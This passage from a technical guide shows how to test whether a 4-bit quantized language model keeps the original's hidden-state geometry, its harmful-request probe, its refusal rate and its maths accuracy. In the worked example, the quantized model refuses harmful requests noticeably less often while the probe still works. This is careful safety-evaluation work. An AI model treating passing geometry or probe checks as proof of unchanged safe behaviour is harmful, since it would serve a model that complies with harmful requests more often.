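The team sets its criteria before running any tests. The overlap between the two models' top 32 directions at layer 20 must stay above 0.95. The probe's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, the refusal rate and accuracy on maths problems must each change by less than 2 points. The test material is 400 documents, 2,000 harmful requests, 2,000 harmless requests and 3,000 maths problems, none of them from the calibration data. Each model generates its own replies in the serving software, but the team measures the geometry by running both models on the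 same saved text.

The controls come first.

| Comparison with the bf16 model | Relative hidden error | Subspace overlap | Refusal decisions that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bf16 run, different batch size | 0.004 | 0.9999 | 1.5% |
| bf16 on a second sample of documents | – | 0.970 | – |
| 8-bit version | 0.02 | 0.999 | 3.0% |
| **NVFP4 version** | **0.19** | **0.976** | **9.0%** |
| 3-bit version | 0.60 | 0.61 | 31% |

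The reruns are nearly identical, and every measure shows a large change for the 3-bit model, so the set-up seems to work. The 4-bit model's hidden states have clearly moved, but its main subspace differs from the original model's slightly less than the subspaces of two text samples differ from each other.

The team then tests its five criteria. "Lost" means the bf16 model flagged, refused or solved an item and the 4-bit model did not, and "gained" means the reverse.

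| Measure | Lost | Gained | Result, with 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | – | – | 0.976 (0.971 to 0.980) | preserved |
| Harmful requests the probe flags | 50 | 36 | −0.7 points (−1.5 to 0.1) | equivalent |
| Harmless requests the probe flags | 10 | 14 | +0.2 points (−0.2 to 0.6) | equivalent |
| Harmful requests the model refuses | 130 | 50 | −4.0 points (−5.1 to −2.9) | changed |
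| Maths problems solved | 165 | 144 | −0.7 points (−1.7 to 0.3) | equivalent |

The whole interval for refusals lies outside the margin. If quantization had no net effect, the probability of 130 or more losses among 180 changes would be less than one in a million, even after correction for five tests. The team can keep its probe and report that maths accuracy is equivalent within 2 points. It can't describe the 4-bit model as equivalent overall, because the model complies with harmful requests more often.

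Since the probe still works at layer 20, the cause may lie in the later layers. The team could restore every layer after 20 to 16 bits and see whether the refusals return. It should also test another 4-bit version before deciding what to serve.

### Four possible outcomes

Geometry and behaviour need separate verdicts. In the table below, "same" means the measures passed an equivalence test, and "changed" means at least one measure's interval lies entirely outside its margin.

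| Geometry | Behaviour | What one can claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | The checkpoints are equivalent within the stated margins, for the layers, texts and behaviours tested. | Try longer replies, other languages and prompts on which the bf16 model is uncertain. |
| same | changed | The measured geometry doesn't account for the change. A frozen probe may still work, but its score may now go with different behaviour. | Measure later layers, and restore groups of layers to 16 bits until the old behaviour returns. |
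| changed | same | The quantized model does the tested tasks equally well with different hidden states. Old probes and steering vectors may fail. | Check for a rotation or a common shift, then run each frozen tool on labelled examples and refit those that fail. |
| changed | changed | Quantization altered both, which doesn't prove that one change caused the other. | Copy bf16 hidden states into the quantized model at the affected layer and see whether the old behaviour returns. |

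The panda preference under 4-bit HQQ comes close to unchanged geometry with changed behaviour. Nemotron after plain QAD comes close to the opposite.

It is tempting to skip the behavioural tests when the geometry looks the same, and there is some theory in favour of doing so. Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, prove that if the output layer is unchanged, the difference between two models' average loss is at most

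K × (root-mean-square hidden error at the last layer),

where K is the largest distance between any two tokens' vectors in the output layer. If the output layer changes too, the limit gains a second term. Across two 8-billion-parameter models and five benchmarks, this limit ranked quantized versions by their actual change in loss with a mean rank correlation of 0.875. Those versions ranged from 2 to 8 bits, which makes them easier to rank than several 4-bit versions would be. The limit was also far above the actual change, especially for the versions that had changed least. And it applies only to average loss, which can stay almost the same while a few refusals turn into compliance.

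Many comparisons won't fit any of the four rows, because an interval will lie partly inside and partly outside its margin. The result is inconclusive, and the next step is to test more items. If that isn't possible, the report should give the interval without using the word "equivalent".
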